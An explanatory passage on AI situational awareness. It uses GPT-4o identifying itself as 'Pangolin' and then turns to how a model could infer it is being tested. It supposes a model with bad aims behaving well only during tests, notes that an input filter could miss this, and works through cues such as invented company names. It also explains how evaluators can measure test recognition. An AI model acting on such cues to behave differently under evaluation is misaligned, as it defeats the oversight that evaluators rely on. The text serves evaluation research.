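GPT-4o's task also resembles that of the robot with four possible gardens. The robot had a complete description of the world but still had to locate itself in it. Likewise, GPT-4o had descriptions of three chatbots and had to work out from its own behaviour which one it was.

### Inferring that it is being tested

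Imran and colleagues are interested in this ability partly because a model could also use it to infer that it is being tested. Training text includes accounts of how researchers test and monitor AI systems, and a model could connect its present conversation with such an account. A model with bad aims could then behave well until the test was over. It could make the inference from details that fit the account, without seeing a telltale word or writing the inference down, so a filter that scans its inputs for warning signs could miss it.

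Their experiments didn't involve tests of this kind, but the inference would have the same form as the one about the wet lawn. The hypotheses are "this is a test" and "this is real use", and the observations are whatever the model can see of its situation. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 conversations are tests. Testers often make up a company, and 30 of the 50 tests mention one that doesn't exist. 30 of the 950 real conversations do too, because some users are writing fiction. A model that notices that a company doesn't exist should then consider a test and real use equally likely. If the conversation doesn't mention a nonexistent company, the probability of a test is about 2 percent.

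These invented numbers show how an evaluator can overrate a model's ability to recognise tests. If this model said it was in a test whenever it saw a made-up company, it would correctly identify 60 percent of the tests, but half of its claims to be in a test would be wrong. An evaluator who looked only at tests would see none of those errors, and would give a score of 100 percent to a model that always claimed to be in a test. To measure recognition, the evaluator needs both tests and real conversations, and has to count the tests the model misses and the real conversations it mistakes for tests.

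Asking a model whether it is being tested can distort the result. Testers ask "Are you being tested?" more often than ordinary users do, so the question is itself evidence of a test. It also supplies a hypothesis that the model might not have thought of. Since models are better at selecting hypotheses than at generating them, a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have suspected a test unprompted. GPT-4o tends to call itself Pangolin without any evidence, and a model might say "yes" to this question without evidence too. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model says "yes" when nothing in the conversation suggests a test.

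A model's statement that it is in a test also doesn't show whether that belief affects its actions. The model may say it is in a test and act as it would have anyway, or it may change its behaviour without saying anything. An evaluator can check by giving it the same task twice, once with the made-up company and once with a real one, and comparing its actions. If the actions differ, the cue affects the model's behaviour, whatever the model says. If they don't, the model may still be responding to another cue that both versions share.

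Models get the background theory for this inference from what people write about AI. GPT-4o could recognise itself as Pangolin only because it had been trained on a description of Pangolin, and the control model without that training never made the connection. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes a detailed account of its tests may give later models the information they need to recognise those tests.
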